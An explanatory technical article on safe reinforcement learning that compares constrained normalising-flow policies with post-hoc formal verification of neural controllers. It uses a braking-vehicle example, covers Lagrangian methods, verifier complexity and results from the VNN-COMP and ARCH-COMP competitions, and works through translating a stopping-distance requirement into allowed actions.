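# Constrained normalising-flow policies for safety-critical reinforcement learning, and the difficulty of verifying neural policies

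## Policies, constraints and normalising flows: what the reader needs first

A constrained normalising-flow policy is a controller, trained by reinforcement learning, whose last stage is a function that can output only actions permitted in the current situation. Engineers want such controllers for robots, vehicles and medical devices, where one wrong action can cause irreversible damage. The more common approach is to train an ordinary neural network to avoid dangerous actions and then look for evidence that it always does. To compare the two approaches, the reader needs some reinforcement learning, a little constrained optimisation and one formula from probability theory.

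### Learning a controller by trial and error

In a simple example, a small vehicle drives along a straight lane towards an obstacle. At every time step, its controller reads the *state* s, here the gap to the obstacle in metres and the speed in metres per second, and outputs an *action* a, here an acceleration between −2 and 2 m/s², where negative values mean braking. The vehicle moves to a new state, and the controller receives a *reward*, a single number that in this example is the distance covered during the step. The *policy*, written π, is the rule that turns the state into an action, or into a probability distribution from which the controller draws an action. In most current work, the policy is a neural network.

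Training aims to maximise the *return*, the sum of all future rewards. Later rewards usually count for less because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 100. J(π) is the average return of a policy π.

The return depends mostly on future rewards, so it can't be calculated from a single step. Many algorithms therefore train a second network, the *critic* Q(s, a), to estimate the return if the controller takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The critic's estimate for one step should equal the reward received plus γ times its estimate for the next step, and training reduces the difference between the two. The policy network, also called the actor, then shifts towards actions for which the critic gives high estimates.

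This scheme does not account for safety. A reward for distance covered favours speed, and the vehicle must collide before the data can show that an action leads to a collision. Learning this way is expensive on a physical machine. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) taught a small four-legged robot to walk without any simulation, in 160,000 steps or about two hours. An untrained policy can make the robot fall, and they noted that too many falls would eventually damage it.

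### A limit at every step, or a limit on the total

An *instantaneous constraint* is a condition on the present state and action that must hold at every step:

c(s, a) ≤ ε

The function c measures the quantity that must stay small, and ε is the threshold. For the vehicle, c could be the distance it would need to stop after taking action a, minus the gap that would then remain, with ε = 0. Every acceleration from −2 to 2 satisfies the constraint when the vehicle is far from the obstacle, but only hard braking does when it is close and moving fast. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) lists torque limits on robot arms, minimum distances between cars and altitude corridors for drones as typical cases. Exceeding a torque limit even once can ruin the hardware.

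Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning instead limits the total cost. The designer assigns a cost to each step and requires that the expected sum of discounted costs, J_c(π), stay below a budget d. This works for wear or energy use, where only the sum matters, but it suits collisions badly because it averages over both time and runs. A vehicle with a budget of 5 may break the rule at five steps out of two hundred and still comply. A policy that crashes once in a hundred runs, at a cost of 100 per crash, has an average cost of 1, which is also within that budget.

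In experimental results, a method that "satisfies its constraint" in the cumulative sense may still have broken the rule at many individual steps.

### Penalties and multipliers

The simplest way to train for safety is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the controller breaks the limit. The designer has to choose the size of the penalty. If it is too small, the controller earns more reward by going fast, even with occasional collisions. If it is too large, it can obscure the reward signal for the task.

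Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2024) encountered the second problem in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Normalizing Flow Policies*. They trained agents to reach targets on a small two-dimensional map while avoiding obstacles and keeping a battery above 20% charge. One agent lost 100 points of reward for every violation. It broke the limits often at the start, then learned to avoid violations, but became so cautious that it never performed the task well within the experiment. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

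A *Lagrange multiplier* removes the need to fix the penalty in advance. The multiplier λ ≥ 0 is a weight on the excess cost, and training looks for a policy with a high value of

J(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

while it adjusts λ alongside. Two updates alternate. The first improves the policy for the present λ. The second adds to λ a small multiple of the measured excess, J_c(π) − d, without letting λ fall below zero. If the budget is 5, the measured cost is 9 and the step size is 0.1, λ rises by 0.4. When the cost falls under the budget, λ drifts down again. Kushwaha and colleagues describe λ as the price of violating the constraint. For any fixed λ the problem is the same as ordinary training with a reward of r − λc, so the method amounts to a penalty that adjusts itself. It remains standard: *SGPC* (2026), a recent add-on for safe reinforcement learning, describes the same two alternating updates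 as the basis of a whole series of algorithms.

The self-adjustment is also the weak point. λ equals its starting value plus a multiple of all the excess so far, so if it starts at zero, it grows only after the policy has gone over the limit. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that this is what control engineers call a pure integral controller, which reacts late and then overshoots. They tested a classical multiplier with PPO, a widely used training algorithm. On a task in which a simulated car pushes a box past hazards, 68% of training episodes exceeded the cost budget, and on a task in which a race car heads for a goal, 81% exceeded it. The rate was under 1% on three of their four tasks with a multi-legged robot, so it depends heavily on the machine and the task.

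Violations also continued after training. In a swimming task, the final policies still went over budget 28% of the time when trained using PPO with an improved multiplier, which also reacts to the present size and trend of the excess. The paper's own method cut that to 14%.

Those figures concern cumulative budgets. Instantaneous constraints are also difficult to enforce with a multiplier, because a single λ weights the sum over all steps. A comfortable margin at one step can then offset an excess at another, unless c counts only violations. In principle, every state needs its own multiplier. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual solution, a neural network that outputs a multiplier for each state. They report that it makes the oscillations worse, because a correction in one state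 also affects neighbouring states. They damp the oscillations with an extra quadratic penalty, but the signal still comes from violations.

*FlowPG* (Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar, 2024) argues that using a multiplier is unsuitable where every action must be valid, because it cannot guarantee zero violations during or after training. Violations during training can be tolerated if the policy is trained only in a simulator, but the lack of a guarantee still matters when the policy moves to the real vehicle.

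### Normalising flows

A *normalising flow* turns a simple probability distribution into a more complicated one by passing samples through a chain of invertible, differentiable functions. The review *Normalizing Flows* (2019) traces the framework to work by Tabak and Vanden-Eijnden in 2010 and its popularity to papers published in 2015. Unlike other ways of transforming random samples, flows are invertible, so each output comes from exactly one input and its density can be computed exactly.

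Start in one dimension. The policy network produces a *latent action* z, an unconstrained real number drawn from a distribution with density π(z), and a function f turns it into the action a = f(z). The probability that z falls in a tiny interval must equal the probability that a falls in the image of that interval. If f stretches the interval to twice its length, the same probability covers twice the distance and the density halves. In general,

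π(a) = π(z) / |f′(z)|

This is the change-of-variables formula. With several action dimensions, such as steering and acceleration, a matrix J of partial derivatives replaces the slope. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f expands or shrinks a small volume around z. Dividing the density at z by this factor keeps the total probability at 1.

Chaining causes no trouble. As Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, explain, the composition of two invertible, differentiable maps is again invertible and differentiable, and their determinants multiply. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

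log π(a) = log π(z) − Σ log |det J|

The sum runs over the maps in the chain, and each J is evaluated at its map's input. The latent action must have the same number of dimensions as the action.

Flows were long uncommon in reinforcement learning, partly because many researchers thought them too inflexible. Ghugare and Eysenbach (2025), in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Models for Continuous Control*, tested a simple flow on 82 tasks and found it competitive with heavier generative models. In imitation learning it needed a sixth of the parameters of a diffusion policy, which builds each action by gradually removing noise. They used flows to make policies more expressive and imposed no safety limits, whereas a constrained policy uses flows to keep actions within such limits.

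### The flow inside Soft Actor-Critic

Soft Actor-Critic, a very common algorithm, already contains a small flow with a built-in limit. It maximises the return plus a bonus for randomness (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018). The bonus is α times the policy's entropy, the average of −log π(a), and it keeps the policy exploring for longer. Computing it requires the density of the actions the controller actually takes.

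The policy network in Soft Actor-Critic outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian. A Gaussian sample can be any real number, but motors have limits, so the algorithm passes each sample through the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), an S-shaped function whose values lie between −1 and 1. *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) calls this squashed Gaussian the most commonly used action distribution for continuous control. For the vehicle, whose limits are −2 and 2, the map from sample z to action a is a = 2 tanh(z). *Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2024) gives the general form, which scales and shifts tanh to fit any interval.

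The slope of this map is 2(1 − tanh² z), and the correction is far from cosmetic. Let z follow a standard Gaussian and compare two actions:

| Latent action z | Action a (m/s²) | Density of z | Slope of the map | Density of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.399 | 2 | 0.199 |
| 2 | 1.93 | 0.054 | 0.141 | 0.382 |

The correction raises the density of near-full acceleration from about a seventh of that of coasting to almost twice it, because tanh compresses a wide range of latent values into a small interval near the limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists omitting this term as a common bug. Here, omitting it would make the entropy bonus favour an ever wider Gaussian, while the actual accelerations concentrated at the two extremes.

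Squashing with tanh can cause problems in training. At z = 5 the slope of tanh is below 0.0004, so hardly any training signal passes back through it to the network. In single-precision arithmetic, tanh rounds to exactly 1 once z exceeds about 9, and the logarithm of the slope becomes infinite. The textbook's code prevents this by adding a small constant inside the logarithm. *FastDSAC* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, drops tanh for these reasons and uses the plain Gaussian, so something else has to keep the actions within bounds.

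Whatever z the network produces, 2 tanh(z) stays between −2 and 2, so the bound holds regardless of training. Rietz and colleagues observe that this use of tanh already makes Soft Actor-Critic a one-step normalising flow, and that the change-of-variables formula would also work with any other invertible function. Soft Actor-Critic uses the same interval in every state, which works for a motor limit but not for avoiding an obstacle. They therefore propose making the function depend on the state, so that its range is the set of actions allowed there.

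### Two claims to test

The case for constrained policies rests partly on the claim that structure can guarantee allowed actions. If the policy's last function can output only allowed actions, the policy cannot take a forbidden one, however badly training goes. This guarantee holds only if someone can specify which actions are allowed in each state and construct an invertible function whose outputs are exactly those actions. That is easy when the allowed actions form an interval, but it may not be for a drone that must stay within altitude and battery limits while keeping a safe distance from its neighbours.

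The other claim is that such a guarantee is hard to give for an ordinary network. Researchers call these networks *black boxes*, which is slightly misleading because nothing in them is hidden. The policy that Haarnoja and colleagues trained for their walking robot had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. A network of that shape for the braking vehicle would contain about 67,000 weights, and anyone with the file could read them all and compute the output for any state. But no single weight or layer corresponds to the rule about stopping distance. Whether the network brakes in time depends on the combined effect of thousands of weights, and an inspector can check this only by computing the output for one state after another. There are infinitely many states to check, because gap and speed vary continuously.

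## Trying to verify an ordinary neural policy after training

A *verifier* is a program that checks a whole region of states at once, since the infinitely many states in it can't be checked one at a time. Its user supplies a network, a region of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. The verifier then proves that no input in the region produces a forbidden output, finds an input that does, or stops without an answer. A verifier is *sound* if everything it reports as proved is true, and *complete* if it would settle every case given enough time. An unsound verifier is of little use for safety, but an incomplete one can still be very useful because it can be much faster.

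### The one-step question

An engineer might require the vehicle to brake at 1.5 m/s² or harder whenever the gap is 10 to 11 m and the speed is 5.5 to 6 m/s. These states leave little room to spare, since stopping from 6 m/s takes 9 m even at the full braking of 2 m/s². The forbidden outputs are then all accelerations above −1.5 m/s², and the verifier has to show that the policy outputs none of them anywhere in this rectangle of states. If the policy ends in the map a = 2 tanh(z), the condition is equivalent to z ≤ −0.97, because tanh always increases, so the verifier can leave out the tanh and check the latent action z.

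In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) call this step-wise verification because it concerns a single decision, not what happens afterwards. They consider it the most mature part of the field.

A proof of this kind applies to a policy without randomness. The squashed Gaussian of Soft Actor-Critic gives every acceleration between −2 and 2 some probability, so the property "never above −1.5" is false for the policy as trained. Engineers can remove the randomness after training by always using the centre of the Gaussian, and verify the resulting policy. This proof offers no protection while the vehicle is still learning, and any further training invalidates it.

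### A network with two neurons

Many verifiers specialise in networks whose neurons apply the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A very small example is

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1

This is just the absolute value of x, so y lies between 0 and 1, and the statement y ≤ 1.2 is true.

*Interval propagation* is the least computationally demanding way to look for a proof. It pushes a lower and an upper bound through the network layer by layer. Each of the two neurons outputs something between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. These bounds are correct but loose, because they allow both neurons to output 1 together, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time. Since 2 is more than 1.2, the result is inconclusive.

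Splitting the input range at 0 solves the problem. For x between 0 and 1, the second neuron outputs 0, so the sum is at most 1. The other half works the same way, so two easy calculations prove the bound.

A better bound makes the split unnecessary here. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and gives y ≤ 1. This method, called *linear relaxation*, works better than intervals because it keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. The bound is still loose at x = 0, where it allows y = 1 although the true value is 0. In a deep network, looseness in one layer loosens the bounds in the next, and eventually the verifier has to split anyway.

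The verifier can split the problem by neuron, fixing whether each ReLU is on (positive input) or off (negative input). The whole network is then a linear function, and linear programming can settle the question quickly. But n neurons have 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, which is 1,024 for ten neurons and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300.

Most of these combinations usually can't occur. In the two-neuron example, only two of the four do, except at the single point x = 0. The braking vehicle has two inputs, gap and speed, so 256 neurons in a first hidden layer divide the input plane with 256 straight lines. The lines create at most 32,897 pieces, far fewer than 2²⁵⁶. The next layer can divide each piece again, so checking them all is still a lot of work.

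### How hard the problem is in general

Guy Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that the one-step question is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A problem is in NP if someone can check a proposed solution in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be translated into it. No method solves all cases of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

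*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) showed that the claim was right but its proof had gaps. To place the problem in NP, Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing an unsafe input and running the network on it, but they had not shown that, whenever unsafe inputs exist, at least one can be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the on/off state of every neuron and solve the rest by linear programming, which also gives the missing limit on digits. The hardness proof relied on a small sub-network that was meant to accept only inputs near 0 or 1 but also accepted everything in between. Katz and colleagues repaired this in an extended version, and Sälzer and Lange gave a different repair.

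Their strongest result covers networks with one hidden layer and one output, and the construction is short enough to follow. It starts from 3SAT, a standard NP-complete puzzle. There are n true-or-false variables and m clauses, each listing three variables or their negations, and the question is whether some assignment makes at least one item true in every clause. Represent each variable by an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, and let the network compute

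y = Σᵢ |xᵢ − ½| − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − tⱼ)

Here tⱼ adds up the three items of clause j, with 1 − xᵢ standing for "not xᵢ". Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, as in the example above, so the hidden layer has 2n + m neurons. The first sum reaches its maximum of n/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. The second sum is then zero only if every clause contains a true item. So the output can reach n/2 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A method that could always decide quickly whether such a network reaches a given output could therefore solve 3SAT quickly.

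Strictly, the NP-complete problem is the search for an unsafe input. A proof of safety has to show that no such input exists, and nobody knows a form of proof that is always short. In practice, anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network once, but they have to take a claim of safety on trust unless the verifier also outputs a proof they can check.

Sometimes the engineer wants to know how much of the region is unsafe, which is harder still to determine. Marzari and colleagues report that computing the exact volume of unsafe inputs is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a problem like 3SAT.

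These hardness results concern the worst networks of each size, and the proof uses networks built to encode logic puzzles, so a particular trained policy is not necessarily hard to verify. Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit, however large the rest of the network. The hardness also applies only to verifiers that must always reach an answer. Interval propagation takes little more time than running the network, but it often fails to reach one.

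### How current verifiers search

*Solver-based* verifiers translate the network into constraints and hand them to a general-purpose solver. For a neuron with input u and output y, one standard translation introduces a helper variable s and a switch k that must be 0 or 1:

y − s = u, y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, y ≤ M(1 − k), s ≤ Mk

M is any upper bound on the size of u. With k = 0 the helper s must be zero, so y = u and the neuron is on. With k = 1 the output y must be zero and the neuron is off. The solver then looks for switch settings and an input that produce a forbidden output. If it finds them, the engineer gets a state in which the policy fails, which is useful for debugging. If it rules out every possibility, the policy is safe in that region.

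*Branch and bound* combines splitting with bounds that are quick to compute. The verifier first bounds the output over the whole region. If the bounds exclude every forbidden output, the policy is safe there. If every output within the bounds is forbidden, the policy fails. Otherwise, the verifier splits the region in two, or splits one neuron into its on and off cases, and bounds each part separately. It discards parts once it proves them safe, so tighter bounds keep the tree of cases smaller. Neurons that stay on, or stay off, throughout the region never need splitting.

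How hard a network is to verify can depend more on how many of its neurons switch than on what it computes. The tool Relusplitter rewrites a network so that neurons that didn't switch before now do. The new network gives the same output as the original for every input, but is harder to verify.

### What the verification competitions show

The annual VNN-COMP competition gives the best picture of what verifiers can do. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe an edition with 25 sets of problems, 16 of them in the main track. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit, and the limits in one set could add up to at most six hours. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, giving up earned none, and a wrong answer cost 150. The organisers scaled the points so that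 every set counted equally. In the main track the seven tools finished as follows:

| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 926 | 946 | 2 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 747 | 354 | 0 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 810 | 786 | 0 |
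| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,122 | 317 | 55 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, runs linear relaxation and branch and bound on a GPU, and adjusts the slopes of its bounding lines to make the bounds as tight as possible. Kaulen and colleagues say the best tools are converging on this design. SobolBox, which came last, samples inputs and reports that a property holds if none of them violates it. Its developer describes those verdicts as unsound.

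α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 problems in all. The same 16 sets contained about 2,700 problems in 2026, so if they were about as large a year earlier, the winner left only around one in twenty unsolved. That sounds close to complete success, but 1,080 of the problems came from a single set about classifying sentences, with networks of some 4,000 parameters. The size of a network also says little without the size of the input region. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, came with some properties in which only one pixel changes. A policy for the braking vehicle is about two thousand times smaller, but its owner needs a guarantee for every gap and speed.

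The benchmark set most like a policy is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs. When researchers first tried to verify them, the running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds per property.

Verifiers can have bugs, and the right answer is unknown for most problems in the competition, so a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. Two of the problem sets address this by using problems with known answers. One consists of 3SAT puzzles turned into one-layer networks, much like the construction above. The other hides counterexamples where the usual attacks rarely find them, so any claimed proof is wrong. The organisers also found that, because of rounding, some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but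 satisfied it on another. They eventually want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

α,β-CROWN also won the following year, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report. The field had grown to 13 tools. Second place went to Vibecheck, a verifier that a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Writing a competitive verifier evidently no longer takes years of specialist work, although the winning method is still the same.

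### Mapping the unsafe states

A single counterexample shows that the policy fails somewhere. A map of all the states where it fails would be more useful for repairing the policy or keeping the vehicle away from those states. The survey by Marzari and colleagues compares methods that compute such maps. On VCAS, a vertical collision avoidance task for aircraft, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. RF-ProVe, a probabilistic method, took 0.3 seconds and found 90.5% of the unsafe region, with an error of 0.06%. PREMAP, which also uses bounds, took 12.8 seconds and found 90.8% with no error. On a harder task about aircraft joining a formation, PREMAP took 656 seconds to find 79% of the unsafe region, while RF-ProVe took 66 seconds to find 90%. The survey lists no exact result for that task.

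A speed-up of twenty thousand times is impressive, and finding 90% of the unsafe states is enough for choosing where to collect more training data. But it can't guarantee safety, because the policy also takes a forbidden action in the remaining 10%, and nobody knows where those states are.

### From one step to a whole journey

Passengers care whether the vehicle crashes, which depends on many actions. Control engineers call the policy and its environment together the *closed loop*, because each action changes the state the policy receives next. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe as small errors compound.

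To verify a closed loop, a tool starts with a set of possible states. It bounds the policy's actions over that set, feeds the states and actions into the equations of motion, and obtains a new set that contains every possible next state. It then repeats the process from the new set. Each round makes the set somewhat larger than necessary, and the excess compounds. If this widens the set by 10% per step, it is 117 times too wide after 50 steps. By then it probably includes a collision, even if no real trajectory comes near one.

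The yearly ARCH-COMP event tests tools on such problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 benchmarks, all with known equations of motion. One benchmark is a more complex version of the braking vehicle. A car travelling at about 30 m/s is 79 to 100 m behind another when the car in front starts to brake. The controller, a network with five layers of 20 neurons, must stay at least 10 m plus 1.4 seconds' travel behind the car in front. All four tools proved that it does, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds. The proofs cover five seconds of driving and one braking manoeuvre, with the initial speeds known to within 0.2 m/s.

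Other benchmarks went less smoothly. The table gives the running times of three tools; the fourth, immrax, attempted only some of the tasks.

| Benchmark | Hidden layers of the controller | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 2 × 64 | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | not proved |
| Same robot, training meant to ease verification | 2 × 64 | proved, 2 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 8 s |
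| Quadrotor drone | 3 × 64 | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 × 256 | undecided | no result listed | undecided |

CROWN-Reach had to split the drone's starting states into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking the range of each starting position and velocity a hundredfold. In another task, balancing a pole on a cart, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds take 500 control steps. CORA verified this task for starting ranges cut to 40% of their width, and the organisers suspect that most tools failed because the control steps are so frequent.

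The docking controller resembles the policies people train in practice. It was trained by reinforcement learning, and its two hidden layers of 256 neurons have the same shape as the policy of Haarnoja and colleagues' walking robot. Simulations suggest that it obeys its speed limit. But CORA's computed set of possible positions grew uncontrollably within the 40 seconds, and JuliaReach could prove that the controller obeys the limit for only half the range of starting velocities. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, which depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft. The benchmark remained unsolved for another year. No controller in the competition had more than about a thousand neurons.

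The tools were also good at finding failures, which is much easier than proving safety because it takes only one bad trajectory. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each took under seven seconds to show that a controller for a simple aeroplane model leaves its safe range.

### Policies with memory

So far the policy's action has depended only on the current state. Many robots can't observe the full state, so they rely on a *recurrent* network, which carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from one step to the next as memory. The same camera image can then lead to different actions depending on what came before. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) found that most work on network verification dealt with single calls to the network. It describes an early attempt to verify recurrent policies by unrolling the recurrent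 network into one long ordinary network. This method covered only a limited number of steps and scaled poorly.

It is difficult to know which hidden states a recurrent policy can reach. If the verifier allows every combination of numbers in the hidden state, it finds failures that no real history could cause. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured this effect on a robot moving through a small grid with obstacles. When they sampled hidden states at random, 24% led to a forbidden action, compared with 1.4% when they kept only those that could arise.

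The RNN-ProVe method records the hidden states that occur during training and trains a classifier to recognise plausible ones. It then samples hidden states, discards the implausible ones and counts how often the policy fails. In a comparison, an adapted exact method took 223 seconds on a 4 × 4 grid with four memory units and 1,050 seconds on an 8 × 8 grid with eight. It did not finish within 45 minutes on a 16 × 16 grid with twelve. RNN-ProVe took less than 0.03 seconds on each grid.

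Its results are estimates, though. On the largest grid, the estimated failure rate was 0.79%, with a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points at 99% confidence, which is consistent with anything from no failures to one in thirty. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, so by the paper's formula, a margin of one in 100,000 would take about 26 billion plausible samples. The classifier's error rate would also have to be below one in 100,000. The method therefore can't establish that a policy almost never fails, though it can expose one that fails often.

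Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are also hard to verify because their attention mechanism is not piecewise linear, so the on/off trick for ReLUs no longer works, and because they take in histories of varying length. Marzari and colleagues list them as an open challenge. VNN-COMP does include transformers for images, but their designers reduced them to two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters so that verifiers might be able to handle them.

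### Small controllers and learned certificates

Defenders of verification can reply that safety-critical controllers are often small, and that the horizon need not be a problem. Instead of following the system step by step, engineers can use a method from control theory and look for a *certificate*, a function of the state whose behaviour over one step is enough to prove a property over any number of steps. A Lyapunov function decreases at every step, so the system settles down. A barrier function marks out a set of states that the system never leaves. Researchers now train neural networks as certificates and use a verifier to check the one-step condition across the whole region. If the check succeeds, the guarantee has no time limit, and slack can't accumulate from step to step.

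This works in practice for small systems. One VNN-COMP benchmark concerns the stability of a drone that moves in a vertical plane. The system has six state variables and the network has 275 parameters. Another benchmark covers nine control tasks with two to six state variables and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and requires the certificate to hold everywhere in a bounded state space. The α,β-CROWN team reported in 2025 that a new way of discarding cases cut the time needed to verify neural Lyapunov functions by more than half.

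Some neural controllers can be verified, but the networks are modest in size. The braking policy, with its 67,000 weights, is about 240 times larger than the drone benchmark's network. To keep everything in ReLUs, the designers of the drone benchmark replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them. The proof therefore holds for the imitation, and it applies to the real drone only if someone bounds the difference between the two. Marzari and colleagues conclude that learned certificates shift the burden of verification rather than remove it.

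### Computation, specification and environment

People who say that neural policies are hard to verify often mean different things, and the remedies differ too.

The complexity results describe the computational obstacle, which is the one that is shrinking. Verifying ACAS Xu used to take days and now takes minutes. Between 2025 and 2026, JuliaReach's developers cut one benchmark from 232 seconds to 66 by reorganising some of their code. Faster hardware and better bounds will keep helping, but if the computation a method needs grows exponentially in the worst case, some policies will always be too large for it.

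More computing power cannot make up for a missing specification, because the verifier still needs a rule for which outputs to forbid. For the braking vehicle, the engineer can write that rule in terms of gap and speed. If the policy receives only camera images, somebody has to define which images show an obstacle 10 m ahead. A benchmark in which an aircraft steers along a taxiway from camera images avoids this problem by using a second network to generate the image from the aircraft's position and heading. The verifier can then work with positions, but its result depends on how faithful the generated images are. Even a clear rule can be hard to express in the format a verifier accepts. The older competition format did not let a limit on the output depend on the input, so the taxiway benchmark needed extra connections that copy the input to the output. The braking vehicle also needs an input-dependent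 limit, since the required braking depends on gap and speed. A more expressive format came into use in 2026.

Closed-loop proofs in particular require a model of the environment. Every ARCH-COMP result assumes that the equations of motion are exact up to a stated disturbance, but real brakes behave differently on a wet road. Small modelling choices can also change whether a controller passes. In the single-pendulum benchmark, three tools proved that the controller meets its specification if it updates its output every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, can only handle a controller that updates continuously, and under that assumption the same network fails.

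A policy with a constraint map mainly addresses the first of these obstacles. If the map can output only allowed actions, engineers can answer the one-step question without searching through the policy network, however many neurons it has. They still have to specify which actions are allowed in each state, and a rule about stopping distances requires a model of how the vehicle moves.

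## Turning a safety requirement into a set of allowed actions

A constraint map guarantees only that the policy's actions stay in the allowed set A(s). If that set contains an action that makes a crash unavoidable, the policy may take it, even though the proof that the policy never leaves A(s) is correct. An engineer therefore has to turn a requirement such as "don't hit the wall" into a condition on the current action that excludes such actions.

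### Limits on actions and limits on states

Some requirements are already limits on the action. A motor has a maximum torque, and a power supply limits how much all the motors can draw together. Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar (2025), in *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example |s₁a₁| + |s₂a₂| ≤ 1. If a₁ and a₂ are the torques on two joints, and s₁ and s₂ are the joints' turning speeds, this formula caps the robot's mechanical power. Dividing a fixed supply among several users leads to similar formulas. In all these cases the formula defines A(s), and the engineer doesn't need to know how the machine will move.

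Other requirements concern the state, such as a drone staying below a ceiling or a battery keeping at least 20% of its charge. Actions matter to these requirements only through their effect on later states. Translating such a requirement into a set of allowed actions therefore requires a model of the dynamics, and may require predicting more than one step ahead.

How far ahead a safety check must look depends on the machine. Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues (2024), in *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints*, trained a simulated arm with seven joints to reach targets among obstacles. The arm had no inertia, so it could stop instantly and stay in any collision-free pose. Checking the next pose was therefore enough. Their other task involved a fixed-wing aircraft, which can't stop or turn on the spot. The policy chose a short curved path, and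 the check tested 64 points along it for obstacles and excessive curvature. The path reached only about two steps ahead, so the aircraft could pass the check and still be heading into a dead end. Theile and colleagues therefore treat this check as approximate.

### Three metres from a wall

The braking vehicle has inertia too. Suppose that the wall is at 10 m and the vehicle is at 7 m, moving at 3 m/s, with a time step of 0.5 s. An acceleration a between −2 and 2 m/s² gives the next position and speed:

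x′ = 7 + 3 × 0.5 + ½a × 0.5² = 8.5 + 0.125a

v′ = 3 + 0.5a

Requiring only that the next position be below 10 m does not prevent a collision with the wall. Even full acceleration takes the vehicle only to 8.75 m, so this constraint allows every action from −2 to 2 m/s². But after full acceleration the vehicle is moving at 4 m/s with 1.25 m left. Stopping from speed v at the full braking of 2 m/s² takes v²/4 metres, which is 4 m here, so the vehicle will hit the wall at about 3.3 m/s even under full braking.

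The mistake can take longer to show. If the vehicle coasts for one step, it reaches 8.5 m at 3 m/s, and the rule still allows it to brake. One step of full braking takes it to 9.75 m at 2 m/s. From there, even full braking would put the next position at 10.5 m, so no action satisfies the rule, even though both earlier actions did.

A better constraint requires that the vehicle can still stop in time after the action:

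x′ + v′²/4 ≤ 10

This is the stopping-distance constraint from the introduction to the example. Substituting the two formulas above and multiplying by 16 gives

a² + 14a + 12 ≤ 0

which holds between −13.08 and −0.92. The brakes can't exceed 2 m/s², so A(s) = [−2, −0.92]. The vehicle must start braking now, although it needs only 2.25 m to stop and has 3 m. Half a second of coasting would use up 1.5 m, twice the 0.75 m that it has to spare.

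### Sets that the vehicle need never leave

The better constraint doesn't run out of allowed actions later, because full braking, −2, is always allowed. The quantity x + v²/4 is the point where the vehicle would come to rest under full braking. Braking fully for one step leaves that point where it is, so if the point lies before the wall now, it will still lie before the wall after the step.

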